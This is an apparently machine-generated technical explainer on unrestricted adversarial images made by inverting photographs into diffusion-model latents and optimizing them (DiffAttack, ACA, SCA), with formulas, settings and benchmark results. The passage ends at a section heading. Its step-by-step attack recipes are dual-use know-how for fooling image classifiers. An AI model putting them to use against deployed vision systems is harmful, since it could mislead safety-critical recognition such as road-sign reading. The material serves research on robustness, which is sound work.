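# Adversarial images made by optimizing the inverted latents and initial noise of diffusion models

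## What these attacks do and the terms they need

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. The classic attack on image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list, adds a faint pattern of noise to a photograph's pixels. A newer family of attacks uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into pictures step by step. The attacker finds the noisy array of numbers from which the generator would reproduce a given photograph, adjusts that array, and lets the generator turn it back into a picture. If the attack succeeds, a person sees the same content as before, but the classifier gives a wrong label.

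Researchers call the array a latent. They call the resulting picture an unrestricted adversarial example because there is no fixed limit on how far its pixels may differ from the original's. Related attacks start from random noise and need no photograph. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey by Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), lists eighteen papers that use diffusion models against image classifiers. Its taxonomy includes a class for attacks that perturb the generator's latent and leave its weights frozen.

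### One photograph through the loop

The example here is a photograph of a goldfinch, 224 pixels square, that the widely used classifier ResNet-50 labels correctly. The settings below come from DiffAttack, an attack that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*. DiffAttack uses Stable Diffusion, a publicly available text-to-image model.

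1. An encoder network compresses the photograph into a smaller array, the clean latent z_0.
2. DDIM inversion, which runs the generator's sampling procedure backwards, takes z_0 through 5 noising steps out of a schedule of 20. The result, z_t, is part picture and part noise.
3. The attacker changes the numbers in z_t slightly (on the first pass, not at all).
4. The diffusion model removes the noise again over the same 5 steps, with the word "goldfinch" as its text prompt.
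5. A decoder network turns the cleaned latent back into a picture.
6. ResNet-50 classifies the picture. The attacker computes how each number in z_t would have to move for the classifier to do worse on "goldfinch", and moves it a little that way.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat 30 times. Over 1,000 test photographs this took ResNet-50's accuracy from 92.7% down to 3.7%.

The inversion depth is the number of noising steps in step 2. A greater depth lets the attacker change the image more, but it also risks losing more of the original picture. Running the loop without changing z_t produces the reconstruction baseline, which should look like the photograph but never matches it exactly. The encoder, the inversion and the decoder cause any difference between the two, so a fair measure of the attack's own effect compares the adversarial image with the baseline.

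### The problem the attacker solves

Let F(x) be the classifier's output for an image x, and y the correct label. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, state the problem this way for their own method, Adversarial Content Attack (ACA):

maximize L(F(x_adv), y) over x_adv, subject to: x_adv is natural

L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, which is easy to compute and differentiate. The constraint that the image be "natural" has no formula, so each method substitutes something it can compute, such as a penalty on the distance from the original, or relies on the fact that a good generator produced the image. The label y must also still be correct for x_adv, though this condition is only implicit in the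 formula. If the attack turns the goldfinch into a convincing robin, a classifier that answers "robin" is correct, but the loss is as high as it would be for a real mistake.

An earlier paper makes this condition explicit. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, bring in an oracle o, which stands for the label that people would give. They then define two sets:

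- A perturbation-based adversarial example is an image x that lies within a small distance ε of some correctly classified test image x', has the same true label as x', and gets a wrong label from the classifier.
- An unrestricted adversarial example is any realistic image with o(x) ≠ f(x), where f is the classifier.

Every member of the first set also belongs to the second. The second definition doesn't require an original photograph, so it also includes images generated from random noise. It even includes ordinary photographs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, which matters for how papers count successes.

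The distance in the first definition is usually an Lp norm of the pixel changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single colour value, L2 is the Euclidean length of all the changes together, and L0 is the number of values changed. Attacks involving diffusion models can also obey an Lp limit. One example is the attack in *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023), which aims to get past purification, a defence that noises and denoises an input before classifying it. Its images stay within an L∞ limit of 8/255 on the small CIFAR-10 images and 4/255 on ImageNet photographs, so no colour value changes by more than 8 or 4 of its 255 steps, respectively. From here on, DiffAttack refers only to a different attack with the same name, the unrestricted one from the goldfinch example.

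A tight Lp limit makes it almost unnecessary to check that an image's label is still correct, since a goldfinch whose pixels have each changed by 4 steps is still a goldfinch. Chen and colleagues object in the DiffAttack paper that pixel attacks leave high-frequency noise which people can notice even when the L∞ value is low, that this noise often exploits quirks of one classifier, and that purification removes it easily. Song and colleagues object on security grounds that someone who wants to fool a car can make a new stop sign, in another font or size, that people still read as a stop sign, instead of altering an existing one. A defence that works only near known photographs gives no assurance against that sign. Both objections are fair, but dropping the limit also removes the guarantee about the label, so something else has to ensure that the label stays correct.

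### Surrogate and target classifiers

Step 6 of the loop needs the classifier's gradients, the derivatives of its loss with respect to the input image. Computing them requires the classifier's architecture and weights. An attacker who has both for the target, the classifier to be fooled, has white-box access. In the black-box setting, the attacker lacks them and can either query the target many times and learn from its answers, or compute gradients on a surrogate, a different classifier whose architecture and weights the attacker does have, and hope that the finished image fools the target too. When it does, the attack is said to transfer. DiffAttack and ACA both aim for transfer.

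Transfer can fail because the loop optimizes against one network. The changes that raise ResNet-50's loss fastest may exploit quirks that no other classifier shares. Much of the earlier work on transfer tries to reduce this overfitting by optimizing against several surrogates at once, randomly altering the input, or adding momentum to the updates. Transfer also depends on whether the attack is untargeted, where any wrong label counts as a success, or targeted, where the attacker needs one particular wrong label. The results for DiffAttack are mainly untargeted, and Chen and colleagues concede that both it and the attacks they compared it with transfer poorly when targeted.

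### How a latent diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model is a neural network that has learned to estimate the noise in a noisy input. The first strong image models of this kind worked directly on pixels, which took a great deal of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, cite training times of 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor. Much of that computation went into detail too fine for people to notice. Rombach and colleagues instead compress images first and run the diffusion model on the compressed version, and Stable Diffusion does the same.

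An autoencoder compresses the image. Its encoder E maps an image x to a latent z = E(x), a grid smaller by a factor f in height and width, and its decoder D maps the grid back to an image. With f = 8, one of the factors Rombach and colleagues tested, the 224-pixel goldfinch becomes a grid of 28 by 28 cells with a few numbers in each. They train the autoencoder for perceptual closeness and local realism, so D(E(x)) looks like x but isn't identical to it. An attack of this family therefore alters some pixels even before it changes the latent.

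The diffusion model then learns from noised versions of these grids:

z_t = √a_t · z_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here ε is an array of independent random draws from a standard normal distribution, and a_t is a fixed schedule that falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step number t rises from 0 to T. The ACA paper writes a_t as α_t and the DiffAttack paper writes it as ᾱ_t. Both mean the running product of 1 − β over the steps so far, where β is the share of noise mixed in at one step. The ACA paper gives 1/√a_T ≈ 14.58 for Stable Diffusion, where T = 1000. At that step z_T is almost entirely noise, because the clean latent has a weight of about 0.07 and the noise a weight of about 0.998.

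During training the network ε_θ receives z_t and t and has to predict ε. The training loss is the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖², averaged over images, noise draws and steps. A network that can predict the noise can also estimate the clean latent, by solving the noising formula for z_0:

ẑ_0 = (z_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε_θ(z_t, t)) / √a_t

At high noise this estimate is poor, so a sampler does not jump straight to it. It moves one step along the schedule, mixing the estimate with the predicted noise in the proportions that belong to the next lower noise level, and then estimates again:

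z_{t−1} = √a_{t−1} · ẑ_0 + √(1 − a_{t−1}) · ε_θ(z_t, t)

This is the deterministic form of the DDIM sampler, which Jiaming Song, Chenlin Meng and Stefano Ermon proposed in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020). Generation starts from the initial noise, z_T, and ends with D(z_0). The older DDPM sampler adds fresh random noise at every step, so the same starting array can lead to many pictures. Without that added noise, z_T and the prompt fully determine the picture, so an attacker who changes the latent knows that any difference in the output comes from that change. Determinism also allows the updates to run in reverse and encode a real image as a noisy latent, as *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* suggests for a sufficient number of steps. The next section covers how exact this reversal is in practice. The sampler can also skip most of the schedule, which is why DiffAttack can use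 20 steps instead of 1,000.

### Prompts, guidance and attention

Stable Diffusion accepts a text prompt, which a text encoder turns into a list of vectors C, one for each token (a word or part of a word). The noise prediction becomes ε_θ(z_t, t, C). DiffAttack uses the name of the image's category as the prompt, while ACA uses a caption from an image-captioning model.

Left to itself the model follows prompts rather loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one model both with and without the conditioning input and combine its two predictions, which buys better-looking samples at the price of variety. In the notation of the ACA paper, with ∅ for the embedding of an empty prompt:

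ε̃ = w · ε_θ(z_t, t, C) + (1 − w) · ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅)

At a guidance scale of w = 1, the sampler uses only the prompted prediction. At Stable Diffusion's default of w = 7.5, it takes 7.5 times the prompted prediction and subtracts 6.5 times the unprompted one. DiffAttack denoises at a lower scale, w = 2.5. A high scale makes it harder to reconstruct a particular photograph because it magnifies small inversion errors at every step. The usual fix is null-text optimization, which tunes the empty-prompt embedding ∅ at each step until guided generation returns to the original photograph.

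The prompt influences the image through cross-attention layers inside ε_θ. Each position in the image grid produces a query vector, and each token produces a key and a value. The layer computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V, where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The softmax term is the cross-attention map, which gives the weight of each token's influence on each position. *A-STAR* (2023), a paper on improving text-to-image generation, uses one 16 by 16 map per token. In its example with a cat and a bird, each animal's map is strongest where that animal appears. In self-attention layers, the queries, keys and values all come from the image grid, so their maps relate regions of the image to one another.

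DiffAttack scatters the cross-attention maps to disrupt the model's recognition of the object, and preserves the self-attention maps to keep the layout. Chen and colleagues justify this by observing that cross-attention mainly carries meaning and self-attention structure. However, Amir Hertz and colleagues found in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) that the spatial layout of a generated image depends on the cross-attention maps. They preserve a picture's composition by copying those maps into a second generation with an altered prompt. An attack that disturbs cross-attention may therefore disturb layout as well.

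### How papers score an attack

Attack success rate is the percentage of attacked images that a classifier mislabels, and accuracy under attack is the percentage that it still labels correctly. The two add up to 100 only if the success rate includes every image, even those the classifier mislabeled before the attack.

The choice of which images to count changes the success rate more for some classifiers than for others. In the DiffAttack experiments with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the target model Mixer-L/16 labels 76.5% of the clean images correctly and 42.2% of the attacked ones. The success rate is 57.8% over all images, but about 45% over only the images that Mixer-L/16 had right at first, assuming that no image went from wrong to right. A reader who compares 58% in one paper with 45% in another could mistake a difference in counting for a difference between attacks.

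Two further measures concern how the images look. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares two collections of images using the statistics of features that a standard network extracts from them. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) uses such features to compare two individual images. For both measures, lower values mean greater similarity.

Chen and colleagues use FID as their main indicator of DiffAttack's imperceptibility, comparing their 1,000 images with the ImageNet validation set. The original photographs score 57.8, the DiffAttack images made with ResNet-50 score 62.6, and images from MI-FGSM, a standard pixel attack, score 81.2. The large gap between the two attacks suggests that DiffAttack's images look more natural, but it is weak evidence that they keep their original content. FID never compares an attacked image with its own original, so a collection in which sharp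 pictures of robins had replaced the goldfinches could still score well. LPIPS does make that comparison, but it measures visual closeness rather than what the picture shows.

### From GANs to diffusion models

Attacks through a generator's latent came before diffusion models could generate good images. The first ones used generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator learns to map random vectors to images by training against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones.

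The closest forerunner is Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, which appeared at a conference in 2018. They trained a GAN generator G and an inverter I that maps a real image to a latent vector from which G roughly reproduces it. To attack an image x, they looked for the vector z nearest to I(x) such that the classifier classifies G(z) differently from x. The search needed no gradients. It drew 5,000 random vectors in a small neighbourhood of I(x), tested them all on the classifier, and widened the neighbourhood until one of them changed the classification. A coarse-to-fine variant was about four times faster.

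The method of Zhao and colleagues had the complete loop of inverting an image, changing its latent, regenerating the image and classifying the result. It also had the loop's characteristic weakness, which is that the search requires the prediction to change but does not check whether the true label stays the same. On 64-pixel photographs of churches and towers, the method changed the prediction from "church" to "tower" by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings and in some cases changing a tree into a tower. Zhao and colleagues considered these changes natural for the domain and informative about the classifier. One could equally say that a church with a new tower beside it is also harder for people to classify.

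Song and colleagues started from random vectors instead of real images. They trained a GAN that takes a class label as an extra input, fixed the label, and followed gradients through its latent space until the classifier predicted a different class. Zhao and colleagues had relied on visual inspection to check their images, but Song and colleagues had five crowd workers label each one, and counted an image as a success only if the majority chose the intended class. Against two defences for handwritten digits with mathematical guarantees, 86.6% and 88.8% of the images succeeded. The guarantees cap the success rate of any pixel attack within an L∞ limit of 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) at 35.0% and 5.8%, but they don't cover images generated this way, so the results don't contradict them.

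The classifier mislabelled every one of these images by construction, so the images that failed were those in which most raters did not see the intended digit. For the digit 1, only 48.3% of images passed against one defence and 57.3% against the other. Even with only ten digits, a generator given a class label did not reliably keep the content fixed, and human raters were needed to detect this.

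Later work continued to use GANs. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) searched the latents of StyleGAN2, a stronger generator, using only the target classifier's outputs, and *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) evolved populations of latent vectors. But GANs work best on narrow kinds of images, such as faces, and attacking a classifier with the thousand ImageNet categories requires a generator that can redraw almost anything.

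Stable Diffusion met that need, and two papers from May 2023 used it independently. DiffAttack, from a group at Beihang University, inverts the photograph part of the way and adds losses on the attention maps. ACA, from Fudan University and Tencent, inverts it all the way to z_T. Because computing the exact derivative through the whole denoising chain takes too much memory, ACA replaces it with a constant, the skip gradient. ACA uses a diffusion model because training on millions of natural images should keep the model's output photorealistic. The DiffAttack paper also argues that denoising strips high-frequency noise from any change to the latent, so the changes that survive tend to be larger in scale and closer to the picture's content, and should therefore transfer better and withstand purification. The generator also limits the attack. With full access to ResNet-50, MI-FGSM and the other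 standard pixel attacks in the DiffAttack paper's comparison reduce the classifier's accuracy to zero, while DiffAttack reduces it to 3.7%.

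## Turning a real image into a latent that reproduces it

Before altering a photograph's latent, an attacker needs a noisy latent that the diffusion model turns back into that photograph. DiffAttack and ACA both start with DDIM inversion, which runs the sampler backwards from the clean latent z_0. Mixing random noise into z_0 gives a latent with the right amount of noise, but the model denoises it into a different picture, which resembles the original less as more noise is added. A later attack, SCA, uses another kind of inversion that stores much of the image outside the latent.

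### Running the sampler backwards

The two formulas for a DDIM sampling step, the estimate of the clean latent and the mixing step, combine into one. For a step from a noisier latent z_{t+1} to a cleaner one, z_t, it reads:

z_t = √(a_t / a_{t+1}) · z_{t+1} + [√(1 − a_t) − √(a_t(1 − a_{t+1}) / a_{t+1})] · ε_θ(z_{t+1}, t+1)

Inversion has z_t and needs z_{t+1}. Solving for it gives:

z_{t+1} = √(a_{t+1} / a_t) · z_t + [√(1 − a_{t+1}) − √(a_{t+1}(1 − a_t) / a_t)] · ε_θ(z_{t+1}, t+1)

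This is still exact but circular, because the network needs z_{t+1} as input to predict the noise. DDIM inversion instead uses the prediction at the latent it already has, ε_θ(z_t, t), which assumes that the noise prediction barely changes between adjacent steps. If the steps are small, adjacent latents are almost the same and the assumption is reasonable. Chen and colleagues explain in the DiffAttack paper that the sampler is in effect using Euler's method to solve a differential equation, which can be followed in either direction. The approximation gets worse with fewer, larger steps.

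An example with a one-number latent shows the size of the error. Let z_t = 1, a_t = 0.9 and a_{t+1} = 0.8, and suppose the network predicts a noise of 0.5. The inversion formula gives z_{t+1} = 0.9428 × 1 + 0.1491 × 0.5 = 1.017. To reverse this step, the sampler computes z_t = 1.079 − 0.158 × (predicted noise). If the network predicts 0.5 again, the sampler recovers the original value of 1.000. But the network now receives 1.017 at a noisier step, and if it predicts 0.55 instead, the result is 0.992. The next step then starts from a slightly wrong latent, which also changes the next prediction, so the errors can build up.

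*DIA* (2025) describes how to cause such errors deliberately, by making small changes to a photograph that are optimized against the whole path of DDIM inversion. The changes spoil later attempts to edit the photograph through its inverted latent. These changes disrupted several editing methods more than earlier protective perturbations, which did not target that path.

### Guidance and null-text optimization

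Classifier-free guidance makes the error much larger. Suppose the network in the same example predicts 0.55 with the prompt and 0.50 without it. At the default scale of 7.5, the combined prediction is 7.5 × 0.55 − 6.5 × 0.50 = 0.875, and the sampler returns to 0.941 instead of 1, which is 7.5 times the error without guidance.

Using the same guidance during inversion does not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues note in the ACA paper that it pushes the inverted noise away from the Gaussian distribution the model expects and causes visual artifacts. ACA therefore inverts at a guidance scale of 1 and denoises at 7.5. DiffAttack inverts at a scale of 0, which leaves only the unprompted prediction, and denoises at 2.5.

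An attacker could also denoise without guidance, but this weakens the attack. When Chen and colleagues varied the guidance scale in DiffAttack, higher values made the images transfer better but look worse. They chose 2.5 because raising the scale from 1.0 to 2.5 made the attack much more successful and changed the FID only slightly.

Null-text optimization keeps the guidance and corrects its error. Ron Mokady and colleagues developed it for image editing in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models* (2022), and both attacks borrow it. It leaves the model's weights and the prompt alone. At step t it tunes that step's empty-prompt embedding, ∅_t, by solving:

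minimize ‖z*_{t−1} − z_{t−1}(z̄_t, t, C, ∅_t)‖² over ∅_t

Here z*_{t−1} is the latent that inversion passed through, z̄_t is the latent that guided denoising has reached so far, and z_{t−1}(…) is the result of one guided denoising step from there. In ACA the procedure runs as follows:

1. Invert the photograph at a guidance scale of 1 and save every latent on the way, from z*_0 to z*_T.
2. Set the scale to 7.5, start at z̄_T = z*_T, and initialize the embedding with that of an empty prompt.
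3. Take one guided step, measure the squared distance to the saved latent z*_{t−1}, and move ∅_t a little in the direction that reduces it. Repeat this a fixed number of times.
4. Take the step with the tuned embedding to obtain z̄_{t−1}. Use that embedding as the starting value for the next step, and continue until t = 1.

In the one-number example, the tuned embedding would have to raise the unprompted prediction from 0.50 to about 0.558. The guided prediction would then be 7.5 × 0.55 − 6.5 × 0.558, or roughly 0.50, and the sampler would return to 1. Each step starts from the latent that denoising has actually reached, so the tuning can also make up for errors from earlier steps.

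ACA represents the photograph by the noise z̄_T, the tuned embeddings, and the embedding of the caption. The attack changes only the noise, because Chen and colleagues reason that the tuned embeddings maintain the quality of the reconstruction and the caption maintains its meaning. But the embeddings were tuned for the denoising path that starts from the original noise. Changing the noise changes that path, and ACA does not tune the embeddings again. A nearly perfect reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the attacked image will stay close to the photograph.

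### How far to invert

DiffAttack, unlike ACA, inverts the photograph only partway because a diffusion model sets the layout and other coarse features in the first denoising steps, when the latent is mostly noise, and adds fine detail later. A change to a shallow latent, one taken after only a little inversion, passes through only the later steps, so it leaves the layout mostly intact. It also gives the attacker little control over the result, because the latent still contains so much of the original picture that denoising tends to restore it. A change to a deep latent also passes through the early steps and can rearrange the scene.

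Chen and colleagues tested this with Inception-v3, an image classifier, as the surrogate. With 10 inverted steps and no other protection for the content, the attacked images had an FID of 97.9. With 5 steps, the FID was 66.7, compared with 57.8 for the original photographs. Adding the constraint on self-attention maps lowered it to 63.5, and adding null-text optimization lowered it to 62.3. Inversion depth mattered far more than the other two measures, at least by FID. Null-text optimization probably helped little because 5 steps at a guidance scale of 2.5 leave less error to correct than ACA's full inversion at 7.5.

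How far inversion takes an image toward pure noise depends on the fraction of the schedule's steps that are inverted. On the model's time scale, inverting 5 steps out of 20 takes the image a quarter of the way, and inverting 5 out of 10 takes it halfway. Chen and colleagues tried 5 out of 10 but left the results out of their comparison because the image quality was too poor and the structure had changed too much.

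A separate experiment suggests how much this protection weakens the attack. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the standard version of DiffAttack reduced the average accuracy of ten other classifiers to 38.2%. Without the structure controls, accuracy fell further, to 25.5%, but the FID rose from 63.9 to 96.2. The controls include the self-attention constraint as well as the limit on depth, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of depth. It does suggest that much of an unconstrained attack's strength comes from changes that also damage the picture. Chen and colleagues say they reduce the inversion depth for images that come out too distorted, so a single setting does not suit every photograph.

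None of these figures separates the damage done by the attack from that done by inversion, which requires a reconstruction baseline. The ACA paper reports one, measured in classification errors. On average, the classifiers mislabeled 6.83% of the clean photographs and 7.36% of the same images after inversion and regeneration with no attack. Inversion alone therefore caused about 5 extra errors per 1,000 images, even at full depth and with strong guidance. ACA's success rates on classifiers other than the surrogate average well over 50%, so inversion error explains almost none of its success.

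This baseline gives less information about how the pictures look, because a reconstruction can blur the lettering on a sign or change a face in the background and still get the correct label.

### SCA and edit-friendly noise maps

*SCA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) attributes ACA's loss of content largely to approximate inversion. It argues that if the inverted latent is slightly wrong, errors accumulate as the attack optimizes it, and even a small change in the latent can alter the image greatly. In one example of such a failure, a woman sitting in a sled disappears from a photograph that also shows a man standing beside her. SCA replaces DDIM inversion with a method that reproduces the latent exactly.

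The method uses the DDPM sampler, which adds random noise at every step:

z_{t−1} = μ_t + σ_t · n_t

Here μ_t is the latent that the model would move to without added noise, σ_t sets the amount of noise, and n_t is an array of random numbers, called a noise map. In ordinary generation the sampler draws n_t at random. To reproduce a photograph, SCA works out which noise maps would lead to it:

1. For every step t, it mixes fresh random noise into the clean latent z_0 at the strength that belongs to that step. This yields a series of latents z_1 to z_T, each with its own independent noise.
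2. Starting from the noisiest latent, it asks the model for μ_t.
3. It solves the sampling equation for the noise map: n_t = (z_{t−1} − μ_t) / σ_t.

Reconstruction then succeeds however poor the model's predictions are, because the noise maps contain whatever the model failed to predict. For example, if the model predicts 0.94 when the next latent should be 1, and σ_t is 0.1, the noise map is 0.6, and adding 0.1 × 0.6 gives exactly 1. The autoencoder's reconstruction error remains, as in the other attacks.

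Inbar Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues introduced such "edit-friendly" noise maps for image editing in *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space*. Neighbouring latents in the series have unrelated noise, so the steps between them are large. The noise maps therefore have higher variance than randomly drawn ones and hold more of the image's content. SCA keeps the maps fixed during the attack, so they still steer the output towards the original after z_T has changed. The construction doesn't imply that the maps are statistically independent and standard normal, although Pan and colleagues describe them that way. Only the noise in step 1 is independent by design. Neighbouring maps share a latent, and a standard normal map could not have the higher variance that the paper says preserves content.

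A DDPM sampler usually needs many steps. SCA cuts the number to between 10 and 20 by using DPM-Solver++, a numerical method that computes each step from two neighbouring latents. Pan and colleagues say that existing attacks typically need about 1,000 steps for accurate inversion, but DiffAttack, which is based on DDIM, is an exception that uses 5.

### How SCA describes the image and changes the latent

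The prompt comes from LLaVA-NeXT, a language model that also accepts images. ACA instead uses the captioning model BLIP-2, which describes one photograph as "a coffee cup with a heart-shaped design in the foam". For the same photograph, LLaVA-NeXT generates a paragraph that also mentions the saucer, the silver spoon and the floral tablecloth. This longer description conditions the diffusion model during both inversion and regeneration, so it constrains details that a short caption leaves open.

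Pan and colleagues compared three prompts on the coffee cup. The content drifted visibly with the short caption but stayed together with the long one. With no prompt, the picture stayed almost identical to the original, but the attack failed. They suspect that the constraints on the content were too strong. A simpler explanation may be that guidance had no prompt to amplify, which would fit DiffAttack's weaker results at low guidance scales. Pan and colleagues mention further experiments that agree with the comparison, but they present only this one picture as evidence.

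SCA attacks the classifier by adding a change δ to z_T, with every number in δ limited to between −0.1 and 0.1. Each of its 10 updates combines the current gradient with those from earlier updates, moves every number in δ by 0.04 in the direction that increases the classifier's loss, and clips δ to the limit. SCA uses only cross-entropy as the loss, while ACA also penalizes squared distance from the original. Pan and colleagues left out this penalty because they judged that it did little to preserve meaning and made the optimization harder.

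SCA estimates how the image depends on z_T by nudging z_T in several random directions and regenerating the image each time. It then combines the resulting differences with the classifier's exact gradient with respect to the image. With ViT-B as the surrogate classifier, the average success rate across ViT-B and four other classifiers was 63.2% with random nudges and 30.7% with ACA's shortcut, the skip gradient. Ignoring the diffusion model's effect on the gradient altogether gave 7.9%, barely above the 6.6% error rate on clean images.

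### What SCA preserves and how fast it runs

Pan and colleagues measured how similar attacked images were to the originals on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their CLIP score is the similarity between the vectors that CLIP, a model trained on images with matching text, assigns to the two images. SSIM compares local structure and PSNR compares pixel values. Higher values mean greater similarity for these three metrics, and lower values mean greater similarity for LPIPS. The table includes NCF and ACE, two attacks that change only an image's colours.

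| Attack | CLIP score | SSIM | PSNR | LPIPS | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCA | 0.890 | 0.816 | 20.6 | 0.136 | 9.85 |
| ACA | 0.744 | 0.514 | 11.0 | 0.597 | 125.33 |
| NCF | 0.885 | 0.814 | 14.4 | 0.319 | 10.45 |
| ACE | 0.832 | 0.989 | 19.7 | 0.180 | 6.64 |

SCA keeps far more of the original image than ACA does on every measure of similarity. Of the ten attacks in the full comparison, it has the best CLIP score, PSNR and LPIPS, though its lead over NCF in CLIP score is tiny. Six attacks beat it on SSIM. The ranking is different on measures that rate image quality without reference to the original. On NIMA, for example, ACA scores 5.54, SCA 5.32 and the clean photographs 5.15, so a generator can evidently make a picture more attractive while replacing much of its content.

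Pan and colleagues leave DiffAttack out of their comparison, which matters for the claim that SCA preserves content because of its better inversion. Chen and colleagues report LPIPS values between 0.126 and 0.154 for DiffAttack, depending on the surrogate, and SCA's 0.136 falls inside that range. The two papers may not measure LPIPS in the same way, but both include NCF and report similar values for it, 0.319 in one and 0.326 to 0.392 in the other. Shallow DDIM inversion with an attention constraint therefore seems to keep an image about as close to the original as exact inversion to full depth does. Pan and colleagues also give no similarity scores for SCA's reconstructions without an attack, so their figures don't separate the effect of exact inversion from that of the detailed captions.

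SCA's attack is about as strong as ACA's. The paper reports average success rates of 58.4% to 62.6% for SCA and 54.4% to 59.5% for ACA, depending on the surrogate. These averages are not comparable, because Pan and colleagues include the result on the surrogate itself, which is always high, in SCA's average but not in ACA's. Without that result, SCA's average is between 0.2 points below ACA's and 0.6 points above it. SCA's advantage is therefore that it keeps more of the original image with about the same success rate.

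The speed figures come from one A100 graphics processor with MobileNetV2, a small classifier, as the surrogate. SCA is almost 13 times as fast as ACA, which Pan and colleagues credit mainly to the new inversion and DPM-Solver++. The abstract's claim that SCA is on average 12 times faster than state-of-the-art attacks applies only to ACA, and four of the other attacks they timed are faster than SCA. SCA's running time also depends on how many random nudges it makes per update, which they don't include in their list of settings.

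## Changing the latent until the classifier errs

Once the attacker has a latent that reproduces the photograph, they look for a nearby latent whose picture the classifier gets wrong. The latent contains thousands of numbers, and changing them one at a time would be too slow, so ACA and DiffAttack use the surrogate classifier's gradient to change them all at once. AdvDiffEdit, an attack from 2026, searches at random instead of using a gradient.

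### ACA step by step

ACA keeps the caption and the tuned empty-prompt embeddings fixed and adds an array δ to the initial noise z_T. In slightly simplified notation, Chen and colleagues choose δ in the ACA paper by solving:

maximize L_ce(F(x_adv), y) − 0.1 · L_mse(x_adv, x) over δ, subject to: ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.1

Here x is the photograph, and x_adv is the picture that 50 guided denoising steps produce from z_T + δ. L_ce is the cross-entropy, and L_mse is the mean squared difference between x and x_adv. The limit keeps every number in δ between −0.1 and 0.1.

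The attack starts with δ and a running total g both at zero, and repeats these steps 10 times:

1. Denoise z_T + δ, decode the result into a picture, and bring any out-of-range pixel values back into range.
2. Classify the picture with the surrogate and compute v, an approximate gradient of the objective with respect to z_T.
3. Divide v by the sum of its absolute values and add it to the running total: g ← g + v / ‖v‖₁.
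4. Move every number in δ by 0.04, up if the matching number in g is positive and down if it is negative.
5. Clip any number that has passed the limit back to 0.1 or −0.1.

A last denoising run turns the final z_T + δ into the adversarial image.

The running total in step 3 is a form of momentum. Suppose the scaled gradients for one number in the latent are 3, −1 and −1 over the first three iterations, in some small unit. Without momentum, the number would go up once and down twice, ending at −0.04. With momentum, the totals are 3, 2 and 1, so the number goes up each time and reaches the limit of 0.1. Many implementations shrink the old total a little at every iteration, but ACA doesn't, so the first gradient counts as much as the last.

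Pixel attacks use momentum to avoid changes that work only on the surrogate, and it seems to do the same here. Chen and colleagues ran ACA with and without momentum, using the image classifier ViT-B as the surrogate, and report that momentum improved transfer significantly. They then added handling for out-of-range pixels, which improved transfer further. They consider both refinements secondary to the attack's main idea.

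### How far the latent can move

A number whose running total stays positive moves to 0.04, then to 0.08, and reaches the limit of 0.1 on the third step, when clipping keeps it from going to 0.12. Moving from there to −0.1 takes five more steps, so 10 iterations allow only one such reversal. Because every number moves by the full 0.04 however weak its gradient is, most of them probably finish at or near a limit.

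For a 512 by 512 pixel image, Stable Diffusion's latent is a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each, or 16,384 numbers. If every number in δ reaches its limit, the length of δ is 0.1 × √16,384 = 12.8. The noise has a length of about √16,384 = 128, since its numbers have a variance of about 1. The change can be at most a tenth as long as the noise, and this ratio is the same at any image size. If δ points in a direction unrelated to the noise, their sum has a length of √(128² + 12.8²) = 128.6. The length of random noise normally varies by about as much as this increase of 0.6, so by this measure the altered latent still looks like ordinary noise.

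That helps explain why the generator still produces a realistic picture, but it doesn't guarantee that the picture shows the same thing. Chen and colleagues assume that the content stays consistent if δ is extremely small. A tenth of the noise is arguably not extremely small, and the assumption can fail, as in the SCA paper's example, where a woman disappears from her sled.

The penalty on squared distance offers little extra protection. The SCA paper measured a PSNR of 11.0 for ACA, which corresponds to a mean squared error of roughly 0.08 for pixel values between 0 and 1. If ACA computes the penalty on that scale, the penalty for this error is only 0.008, while lowering the probability of the correct label from 50% to 1% raises the cross-entropy by 3.9. This supports dropping the penalty, as the SCA paper does.

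DiffAttack sets no explicit limit on how far the latent can move. It uses the AdamW optimizer, which scales the step for each number in the latent according to the recent size of its gradients. At DiffAttack's learning rate of 0.01, each number normally moves by at most about 0.01 per iteration, or about 0.3 over 30 iterations. This isn't directly comparable to ACA's 0.1, because ACA changes almost pure noise, while DiffAttack changes a latent that still contains much of the picture.

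In practice, DiffAttack's learning rate controls the trade-off between attack success and image quality. Chen and colleagues tested a targeted version of the attack, which tries to make the classifier VGG-19 give one particular wrong label. At the usual learning rate, it succeeded on 61.4% of images, with an FID of 74.7. At ten times that rate, it succeeded on 99.8%, but the FID worsened to 147.2. Running the untargeted attack for more iterations also makes it stronger but reduces image quality.

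Even the usual settings allow large changes in the pixels. In one example, the journal version of the DiffAttack paper, Chen (2024), compares DiffAttack with three pixel attacks on the same photograph. The largest change to any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.84 for DiffAttack and 0.063 for each pixel attack. A change as large as 0.84 can still be hard to notice if, for instance, an edge has shifted slightly.

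### Why the exact gradient needs so much memory

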